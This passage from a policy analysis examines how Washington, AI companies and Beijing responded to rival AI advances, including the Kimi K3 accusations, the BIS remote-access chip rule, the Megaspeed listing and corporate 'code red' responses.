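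A year after R1's release, the United States was prepared to sell China much better chips than it had been before. It had also withdrawn the Biden administration's rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips in May 2025 without replacing it. The president had acknowledged the challenge within a week of R1's release, so disbelief doesn't explain these decisions. His officials disagreed over whether selling chips to China weakened the American lead or protected it, and whichever side prevailed could reverse the other's decisions without asking Congress.

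### Kimi K3 and the accusation against Moonshot

American technology shares fell in response to K3's release, a drop that Semafor compared to the DeepSeek shock. This time officials reacted with hostility from the start.

| Date | Event | Days from K3's release |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2026 | BIS reminds exporters that sales to Chinese-owned firms abroad need a licence | 46 before |
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | 0 |
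| 22 July 2026 | White House science director accuses Moonshot; 179 start-ups write to oppose a ban | 6 after |
| 19 October 2026 | Washington sanctions five Chinese companies over Google's AI trade secrets | 95 after |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension of its affiliates rule | 116 after |
| 15 November 2026 | BIS announces the remote-access rule | 122 after |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect | 126 after |
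| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for data centres already serving Chinese companies to get a licence | 216 after |

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made the accusation in a post on X. *White House* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as writing that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and also used GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which American companies may not sell to Chinese firms. Kratsios also said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model Fable.

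Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same week, according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). A spokesperson for BIS, the export-control agency, confirmed that it was formally investigating Moonshot and other Chinese firms over their use of the chips. The administration was also reportedly considering banning or limiting foreign open models.

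Kratsios had made three charges, and each needed a different response. If Moonshot bought GB300 servers, it broke existing rules, which called for an investigation. Renting GB300s in someone else's data centre was a legal grey area, so stopping it required a new or at least clearer rule. Distillation depends on getting another model's answers, not on chips, and that model's developer can make it harder by blocking suspicious accounts.

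Distillation probably does not account for most of what K3 can do. The charges are competing explanations for its quality, since the more computing power Moonshot needed for training, the less of its success distillation can explain. The dates are another reason for doubt. Anthropic published its technical documentation for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, five weeks before K3 came out. If that was the model Kratsios meant, Moonshot had time to use its answers late in training, but hardly to build a large model around them. Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax earlier in the year of distilling its models on an industrial scale, so Moonshot may also have learned from older ones.

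### The case against a ban

On the day of Kratsios's post, 179 start-ups wrote to the administration through the Little Tech Association. They argued that cutting them off from foreign models would protect large American companies from competition and act as "a tax on intelligence". Many start-ups build their products on Chinese models because the models are cheap and can be modified. David Sacks, who had left the White House but still had influence with the president, wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that light regulation was keeping the country ahead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models.

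Everyone in this argument had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia profits when anyone runs a model, whoever made it. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public and would have gained from a ban on cheaper competitors. The start-ups' point about prices is still hard to dismiss, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost much less than an American model in the British tests.

A ban would also have come too late to keep K3 out of hostile hands. Moonshot was about to publish the weights, and nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them. Semafor's technology editor argued that governments can't stop software at the border and should harden their own defences instead. That seems right for an open model that is already out, but it doesn't settle what to do about the next one, whose developer still needs the resources to train it.

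The October sanctions and the November rule left American companies free to use Chinese open models. It is impossible to tell whether the start-ups' letter brought this about, but officials avoided a dispute over those models by choosing measures that burdened Chinese companies, data-centre operators abroad and their suppliers.

### What the November rule says

BIS dated its announcement 15 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the agency filed the text for public inspection the next day, and the rule took effect on publication on 19 November. The interim final rule is open for comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

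The text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does four things:

- It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.
- It requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the supplier files reports.
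- It makes it harder for chip factories to show that a processor they have made for a foreign designer is not a restricted AI chip.
- It formally repeals the Biden administration's rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced.

The first of these is the new idea. A large amount means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is

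12,000,000 / 15,800 = about 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 750. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the repealed Biden rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

It is still enough to do something with. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. On 760 chips that would take

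2,800,000 / 760 = about 3,700 hours, or five months

A Chinese company renting just under the limit could therefore still train a model like the one behind R1, but probably not one near the frontier of late 2026. It could also rent from several data centres, because BIS adds their capacity together only if they are linked to share work. Separate centres would be of little help in training a single model, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for running a finished one.

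If a data centre in Malaysia that owns 5,000 H100s starts renting 1,000 of them to a Beijing AI company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, and the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Renting them to a Singapore company that trains models for the Beijing one also counts, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Exporters have to ask the data centre who its customers are and who controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the centre won't answer, the law presumes the exporter knew the chips were for a prohibited use.

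BIS will decide applications under the data-centre control case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It also exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, which lets Chinese shopping sites and social networks keep renting chips for that purpose. Data centres that were already selling large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. That deadline falls seven months after K3's release, by which time a leading laboratory would typically have released four more models.

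### A loophole three years old

In October 2023 BIS barred the export of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and that companies built data centres there to rent computing power to Chinese customers.

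BIS now maintains that this rule covered some of these rentals all along. Under its new text, chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them through somebody else, or if it remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. But WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A company that relied on this advice would have a decent defence.

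BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over this kind of rental, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. Introl reports that the House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate did not pass it, and BIS issued the rule without it ten months after the House vote. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether the law permits every part of the rule. If a court finds that it doesn't, it could strike down what was the fastest part of the response to K3.

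The May guidance is a smaller example of the same slowness. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that BIS was only confirming a licence requirement from November 2023 for Chinese-owned companies abroad. Some exporters had evidently concluded that the requirement had lapsed when the government stopped enforcing the Biden rule. BIS told honest data-centre operators that they could keep using their chips until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

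The new rule took effect 126 days after K3's release and 37 months after the October 2023 rule, which did not mention renting. The second figure is a fairer measure of how long Washington took to respond to the loophole, though nobody can say exactly when officials first had credible evidence that Chinese laboratories were using it to train advanced models.

### Did K3 cause the rule?

The rule closely fits Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot had used restricted chips in Thailand, which is one of the five countries on the new list. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), doesn't mention Moonshot or K3. Unusually, it describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the departments were split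 over whether to issue the rule. Bessent's Treasury was the department that had threatened sanctions in the week after K3's release, so K3 is a plausible reason for its interest in chips.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, gives a different cause, calling the rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. Huang had resigned as chief executive days before the announcement, amid a scandal connected with Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for possible export violations. He returned after 11 days. The scandal made chip diversion front-page news, and nobody in the administration would have wanted to be seen defending the loophole that week.

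But the scandal cannot explain the rule's text, which runs to 132 pages by the National Law Review's count. Officials could not have drafted that in a few days while also deciding which chips, countries and customers to cover. One of the Review's contributors calls the rule "long-awaited". The order of events also suggests that the rule was nearly ready when the scandal broke. Adding a company to the Entity List takes only a committee vote, yet the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed after the rule came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Officials responding to the scandal would more naturally have started with Megaspeed, the company at its centre.

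The October sanctions are the weakest candidate. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that Washington imposed them on five Chinese companies for allegedly stealing trade secrets about Google's AI. Washington had used the underlying law, which targets theft of American intellectual property, only once before and never against Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and a week later proposed a law to punish foreigners who take Chinese trade secrets. Both this case and the K3 accusation concern alleged theft of technology, but a rule on renting chips would not have stopped the alleged theft from Google. The sanctions Bessent had threatened over K3 were also separate from these and concerned a different American company's model.

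Most likely, officials had known about the problem for years and had a remedy in the House bill. K3 gave them a prominent example and four months to write the rule, and the Nvidia affair probably determined which week they issued it. Morrison Foerster adds that Washington expected the next Congress to question the administration closely about diverted chips, which was another reason not to wait. Without K3, a similar rule would probably have come eventually, but the administration had left the loophole open for the eighteen months before K3, even after R1.

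### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

In the same month, November 2025, the government suspended one measure against China, the affiliates rule, for a year as part of a truce in its trade dispute with Beijing, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). The rule had been in force for about six weeks. BIS had issued it in September to extend the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, so that listed firms could not buy through unlisted subsidiaries.

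The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. China announced the same day that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American organizations for two more months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that this implemented an agreement from the latest trade talks.

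BIS therefore set aside the affiliates rule as a concession to Beijing and issued the November rule against Chinese companies six days later. The affiliates rule affects trade with thousands of firms in every industry, while the November rule affects large customers of AI chips, so the two decisions are less contradictory than they look. But a company that the affiliates rule would have covered can keep buying many other controlled goods while the truce lasts. No official doubted the evidence, and BIS had already written the affiliates rule, but the president wanted something else from China more.

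### The bills in the defence act

Because any administration can suspend rules made by the executive branch, supporters in Congress of tighter controls tried to put them into law. Their method was to attach them to the annual defence authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reports that this failed in 2025. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese customers. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators removed it from the final defence act.

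In 2026 three bills got further:

- The AI Overwatch Act, also from Banks, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access, which would give the November rule the legal basis it may lack.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require that advanced chips sent abroad carry a means of tracking where they are.
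- The Match Act would restrict more of the machines that companies such as ASML sell to Chinese chip factories. American officials would first negotiate with the allies, and then apply the controls to foreign companies directly.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the congressional leaders to agree to include the bills in the final package. The negotiators made few changes, but one matters to China's factories. An earlier version of the Match Act would have stopped ASML from servicing certain machines already in China, while the final version lets the company apply for American permission to do so. The bills had passed the stage at which the Gain AI Act failed, but as of 4 December neither house had voted on the package, and the president still had to sign it.

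Even if the president signed the bill before the end of the year, nearly two years would have passed since R1. For most of that time, the bills' supporters had to persuade a White House that was allowing chip sales to China and a Senate that had not acted on the House's remote-access bill. But the law would be much harder to reverse than the 2025 H20 restriction, which the administration imposed and later lifted, each time in a single conversation with Nvidia.

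## AI companies as first responders to a rival's advance

OpenAI and Meta reacted within a week of DeepSeek's release of R1, while Washington took 79 days to restrict one more chip. AI companies can declare an emergency, move staff and release a product while officials are still asking for briefings, though most of the products that came out quickly were nearly finished beforehand. Companies have also acted against Chinese users of American technology before the government did. Nvidia stopped selling to a suspect customer 17 months before the Commerce Department restricted that customer, but more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware still reached the customer's subsidiary.

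### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot threatened Google's main business, because people could ask it questions they would otherwise have typed into a search engine. On 21 December The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassigned teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments to build AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

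Google could move that fast because it already had the technology. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a language model that Google had shown in May 2021 but not released to the public, partly because managers feared that its mistakes would damage the company's reputation. The code red therefore mainly made Google more willing to take that risk.

Developing new models took much longer. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. The merged laboratory released the Gemini family of models on 6 December, 371 days after ChatGPT's release.

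Google also had earlier warning, and its delay looks much more like a government's when measured from 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT. Google's own researchers had built a chatbot comparable to ChatGPT by 2021, but managers had no proof that the public wanted one until ChatGPT came out.

### Two alarms at OpenAI and one at Meta

On 27 January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 an impressive model and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. R1 is very unlikely to have sped up that release, because OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and promised it for about the end of January.

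R1 probably had more influence on OpenAI's decision to release an open-weight language model, its first since 2019. At the end of January Altman said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. He announced the new model on 31 March, and OpenAI released it on 5 August. He also said the company had been thinking about the idea for a long time, so R1 may only have raised its priority.

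Meta set up four "war rooms" of engineers within a week of the release of DeepSeek's R1, according to The Information. Two studied how DeepSeek had cut its costs, one studied what data it had used, and one considered how Meta might restructure its own models. Meta released its next models, Llama 4, on 5 April 2025. It had been training them since at least October 2024, before R1 came out, so the engineers may have changed the models, but Meta did not start them in response to R1.

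OpenAI's own code red was a response to Google. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and on 1 December Altman told his staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. He put off work on advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Ten days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which its executives said they had been working on for many months. The Verge had reported that OpenAI originally planned to release it later in December. If so, the code red brought the release forward by two or three weeks at most.

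| Company and rival's release | First sign of alarm | First product | New work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, after ChatGPT | 21 days | Bard, 111 days, from existing technology | Gemini, 371 days |
| OpenAI, after R1 | 7 days | o3-mini, 11 days, already scheduled | Open-weight model, 197 days |
| Meta, after R1 | Within 7 days | Llama 4, 75 days, already in training | None clearly due to R1 |
| OpenAI, after Gemini 3 | 13 days | GPT-5.2, 23 days, already in development | None clearly due to Gemini 3 |

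The Army's Explorer satellite followed the same pattern in 1958. When a company or government responds quickly, it nearly always uses something it already has. Companies are still much faster in the first column. They took one to three weeks to accept that they had a problem and decide what to do about it, while the British cabinet took five months in 1909.

### Why companies are quicker

An AI company gets much of its evidence of a rival's gains from its own business records, which a government has to ask for. OpenAI can see every day how many people use ChatGPT and whether they are leaving, and Anthropic can see when thousands of accounts start sending its models similar questions.

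A chief executive can also act alone. Altman's memo combined acceptance, decision and authorization, stages that in Washington involve the president, several departments and often Congress. He could delay the advertising project without legislative approval, and he would lose little if Gemini 3 proved less of a threat than it looked.

Companies have usually planned the spending already, too. Meta announced on 24 January 2025, before the market crash over R1, that it would invest $60 billion to $65 billion that year. For 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending, up 77% from 2025, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter results.

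| Public budget | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Government-owned AI infrastructure, Pentagon request for fiscal 2027 | $46 billion | 23 days |
| Pentagon's ceiling for moving money between accounts, fiscal 2023 | $6 billion | 3 days |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), fiscal 2025 | about $191 million | 2.3 hours |
| CAISI's operating budget | $15 million | 11 minutes |

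The comparison makes the companies look more responsive than they are, because they spend most of this money on data centres for paying customers and none of it on customs inspections or intelligence on Chinese laboratories. CAISI needs more engineers rather than a share of the $2 billion spent on construction each day. But a company that has built computing power ahead of demand can use it for a new model the same week a rival surprises it, while a new Pentagon programme would normally wait 19 months for funds.

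### Warnings about distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on answers from its model, Claude. It said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that MiniMax had held most of them. About five months later, the White House science director accused Moonshot of the same practice.

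When David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused DeepSeek in January 2025 of distilling OpenAI's models, companies seem to have already found the evidence. Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had noticed people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Distillation leaves traces in a company's account records, so its staff will nearly always see them before an intelligence agency does.

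Anthropic could block the accounts but could not punish anyone in Beijing, so it wrote to members of Congress. Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, called the practice "IP theft and industrial espionage" and a national security risk for the United States and its allies, according to The Straits Times. Bill Gurley, a former venture capitalist, replied in The Washington Post that lobbyists were presenting ordinary competition as a security threat.

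Like Mulliner with his idle gun works in 1909, Anthropic stood to gain if the government believed its warning. The warning may still be true, but it is harder to check than Mulliner's was, because an outsider would need the account records and a way to link false names to a Chinese laboratory. The FBI, the NSA and CISA made a similar accusation in September 2026, but it adds very little support if they relied on the companies rather than on evidence of their own.

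Anthropic had also changed its sales terms before the government changed its rules. In early September 2025 it stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever those companies were based. Later that month, BIS issued its affiliates rule, which had a similar 50% test.

### Nvidia, Commerce and Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, traces the company to 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors, set up an offshore unit. Investigators suspect that Megaspeed passed chips on to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and as of early December 2026 no prosecutor had announced charges against it.

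| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list; American and Singaporean officers inspect the company |
| Autumn 2025 | White House and intelligence officials start pressing Commerce to act, according to Axios |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | Nvidia hardware worth more than $800 million reaches Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary |
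| 13 November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complains publicly that Commerce has not listed Megaspeed |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List |

MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarizes the joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that gives the early dates. Based on those dates, the government detected the problem first, and Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records. Nvidia took about a month from that request, while the government took about 18 months.

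The joint statement does not explain why Nvidia stopped selling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. The chips typically arrived inside computers that sat in boxes for weeks or months, and Nvidia had the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the list.

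### What the Entity List required

Nvidia needed only one lawyer's decision to cut off a chip buyer. It did not have to publish its reasons, prove anything or consult another company. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) warns other buyers that a supplier can cut them off in this way without official notice.

Commerce needed somewhat more. BIS set out the procedure in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), an earlier rule that listed other companies. The government must have reasonable cause to believe, from "specific and articulable facts", that a company is acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to prove a crime. After the interdepartmental committee votes, BIS publishes a rule naming the company. The Megaspeed rule took effect as soon as officials put it on public display, according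 to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

The government must also be ready to defend a listing. One of the six related companies was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba that had lent Megaspeed money. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reports that Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and promised to use every legal avenue against it.

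None of this explains the 18-month delay. In The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*, Bessent says the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had all favoured listing Megaspeed for months. The trade representative has no seat on the committee, but the other three would have had three of its five votes if the Treasury took part. Without the Treasury, State and Defense would have had two of four votes and needed Energy's. But Commerce chairs the committee and writes the rule. "Commerce has the pen," Bessent said, adding that the government already had all the authority it needed.

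Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted listing Megaspeed because doing so might raise trade tensions with China, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. Axios's sources were anonymous, and Commerce denied one exchange in the report, in which Bessent supposedly asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the list. But a policy of avoiding disputes with Beijing would also explain the department's other delays. It had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) repeats a Reuters finding that it had also held off listing DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT.

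Critics suspect that Nvidia used its influence, and House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether it had. A person familiar with the BIS investigation denied to the Associated Press that it had (*Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). Another possible reason is that the Justice Department had taken over the case, since prosecutors sometimes want other agencies to leave a suspect alone. But Megaspeed had known since the June 2025 inspection that investigators were interested in it.

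Commerce acted after the press reported that Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said the department still owed Congress an explanation for the delay (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

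### What got past Nvidia's block

Nvidia quickly decided to block Megaspeed, but shipping records that The New York Times obtained show more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reaching the Malaysian subsidiary after the block. Most of it was listed as containing Blackwell chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* notes that Nvidia has not explained why the shipments continued.

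A recent smuggling case in Taiwan helps to show how much computing power this was. The 74 Blackwell servers in that case were worth nearly $40 million, or about $540,000 each. At that price,

800,000,000 / 540,000 = about 1,500 servers

Servers of this kind often hold eight chips each, which would bring the total to about 12,000. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on about 2,000 older, slower chips. The records do not show that the hardware went on to China, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

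A private list binds only the company that keeps it, and Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell to other firms. Huang told senators that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". He also conceded for the first time in public that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Entity List, by contrast, binds everyone who exports controlled American goods, and the government can prosecute violators.

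The Entity List is also public, whereas Nvidia disclosed its block only in November 2026, so a server maker could have gone on supplying Megaspeed in good faith. In October 2025, four months after the block, Nvidia even denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. The following month Huang said Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he stood by his statements and said he had learned of the block only "sometime later".

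The listing may have added little by the time it came. Chris McGuire, a former export-control official in the Biden White House, pointed out that Commerce had left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Without it, he argued, the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware disagreed, because a separate American rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. The November rule already required a licence to send such chips to Singapore and Malaysia, but officials will now refuse Megaspeed one by default. The listing would have done far more in October 2025, before the $800 million of hardware arrived.

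### How far can governments rely on companies?

Companies have the records and the engineers, and they can refuse a sale immediately, so they can sometimes do by contract what Congress is still debating. At the end of November 2026, before Congress had voted on the Chip Security Act, Nvidia said it would require buyers outside the United States to run software that reports where their AI servers are. According to NDTV Profit, it also told buyers it would no longer supply anyone who rents more than half of their processors to Chinese companies. BIS uses the same share in its November rule, so Nvidia seems to be following the regulator on this limit.

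It also seems unfair to blame companies for every gap in the rules. The US government has changed its rules about which chips China may buy several times. Daniel Newman, head of the technology research firm Futurum, argues that Nvidia did its best in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient", and that regulators have to spell out what they want.

But Nvidia put little effort into checking. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees are on its trade compliance team. Since 2022 the company has spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team. It was also unclear who was in charge of export compliance. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as the person in charge, but Teter told them he was not.

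Nvidia also had reason to hope that the warnings were wrong, since every chip it refuses to sell is lost revenue. In December 2025, six months after the block, Huang was asking the president and Republican senators to allow more sales to China, arguing that restrictions had not slowed the country's progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Anthropic has the opposite interest, so an official who hears from both companies can at least compare their accounts.

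The code reds are a poor model for national defence, because Google and OpenAI declared them over each other's products to protect their market share. A Chinese model that was excellent at planning cyberattacks but useless as an office assistant would take few customers from OpenAI, and might not alarm the company. Building a better chatbot in response also would not protect a power station from such an attack.

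Hurry can also make the products less safe. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that the head of Google's AI governance group had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard unready for release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing some models from months to days. OpenAI's safety framework from the same month allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce the decision.

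Companies are therefore most useful to a government for detection and for the first temporary block. They are much less useful when the right response would reduce their sales. When a House committee opened an investigation into Nvidia's sales in April 2025, the company answered that "if the government felt otherwise, it would instruct us", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia says it follows export laws 'to the letter'*. That is a reasonable position for a company, but it leaves a gap if the government doesn't give the instruction. If companies had been required to report decisions not to sell to BIS, and BIS had been allowed to pass those reports on to other suppliers, part of that gap would have closed in June 2025 without a Commerce decision on a listing.

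## Whether China mobilizes faster against a rival's AI lead

The dates since 2016 only partly support the Chinese government's reputation for responding to foreign advances faster than Washington can. Beijing took 16 months to publish a national AI plan after a computer beat a Go champion, and more than 19 months to set up a chip fund after the American controls of October 2022. Chinese ministries and the US Commerce Department can both restrict trade on the day they decide to.

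### How an order passes down

Under what Chinese leaders call the whole-of-nation system, ministries, state funds, universities and firms work together on priorities chosen by the Communist Party's Politburo and a handful of party commissions. One such commission, the Central Science and Technology Commission, dates from March 2023. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the priorities into plans and regulations, and ministries write the detailed rules. Provinces and cities then write their own versions and add land, tax breaks and money. The party controls promotions at every level, so local officials have a strong reason to be seen carrying out an order, whether or not it suits their city.

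China's government sets its priorities in five-year plans. The party's Central Committee publishes recommendations in the autumn, the planning ministry drafts an outline from them, and the legislature approves it the following March. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, describes the document as providing "guidance and regulation for the conduct of social actors". The plan signals what officials will reward, but its priorities still need funding.

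Much of the money comes from state investment funds, which buy shares in companies instead of giving them grants. The finance ministry, state banks, state-owned companies and local governments provide the funds' capital. A fund can therefore invest without waiting for the kind of yearly vote that delays the Pentagon so much. The government can also press banks to lend. Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the new plan, notes that major banks began to increase lending to technology firms in the same month, some aiming for growth of about 30%.

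China's regulations on supply chain security show how long a ministry can take to issue rules under a State Council order. The State Council released the regulations on 7 April 2026, and the commerce ministry issued its rules for investigations under them on 22 June, 76 days later. Xinhua's *China issues, implements rules for industrial, supply chain security investigations* (2026) reports that the ministry's 22 articles took effect at once. *Caught in the Crossfire*, by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, says that drafting of the regulations "almost certainly began in 2025".

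Chinese decisions are hard to time because Chinese ministries leak less than American agencies. The press often learns of an American rule months ahead, as it did with the chip controls of October 2023. With Chinese decisions, outsiders tend to see the announcement but miss the drafting, so China's response looks faster than it was.

### Four replies

The foreign event was public in each of the four cases below, so detection took no time. The figures are days from that event.

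| Foreign event | Announcement | State money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 15 March 2016 | National AI plan published: 492 | First research programme opens: 941 | No single product |
| Huawei goes on the Entity List, 16 May 2019 | Second chip fund registered: 159 | State funds agree to invest in SMIC's advanced plant: 365 | Mate 60 Pro: 1,566 |
| US chip controls, 7 October 2022 | Third chip fund registered: 595 | Fund sets up two investment arms: 816 | Too early to tell |
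| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Politburo calls for work on general AI: 149 | National AI fund registered: 779 | DeepSeek R1: 782 |

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go four games to one. Go matters far more in China than in the United States, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the match China's Sputnik moment. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, three games to none. Chinese authorities stopped live broadcasts of that match. On 20 July the State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

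The plan came 54 days after Ke Jie's last defeat, but a document covering research, industry, education, law and defence took longer than that to write. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had begun studying what it called "AI 2.0" in late 2015, before either match. On 16 March 2016, one day after Lee Sedol's last game, the legislature approved a five-year plan that mentioned AI, too soon for the game to have prompted the mention. AlphaGo probably helped the engineers win support for an existing proposal, as Sputnik had helped American supporters of education spending.

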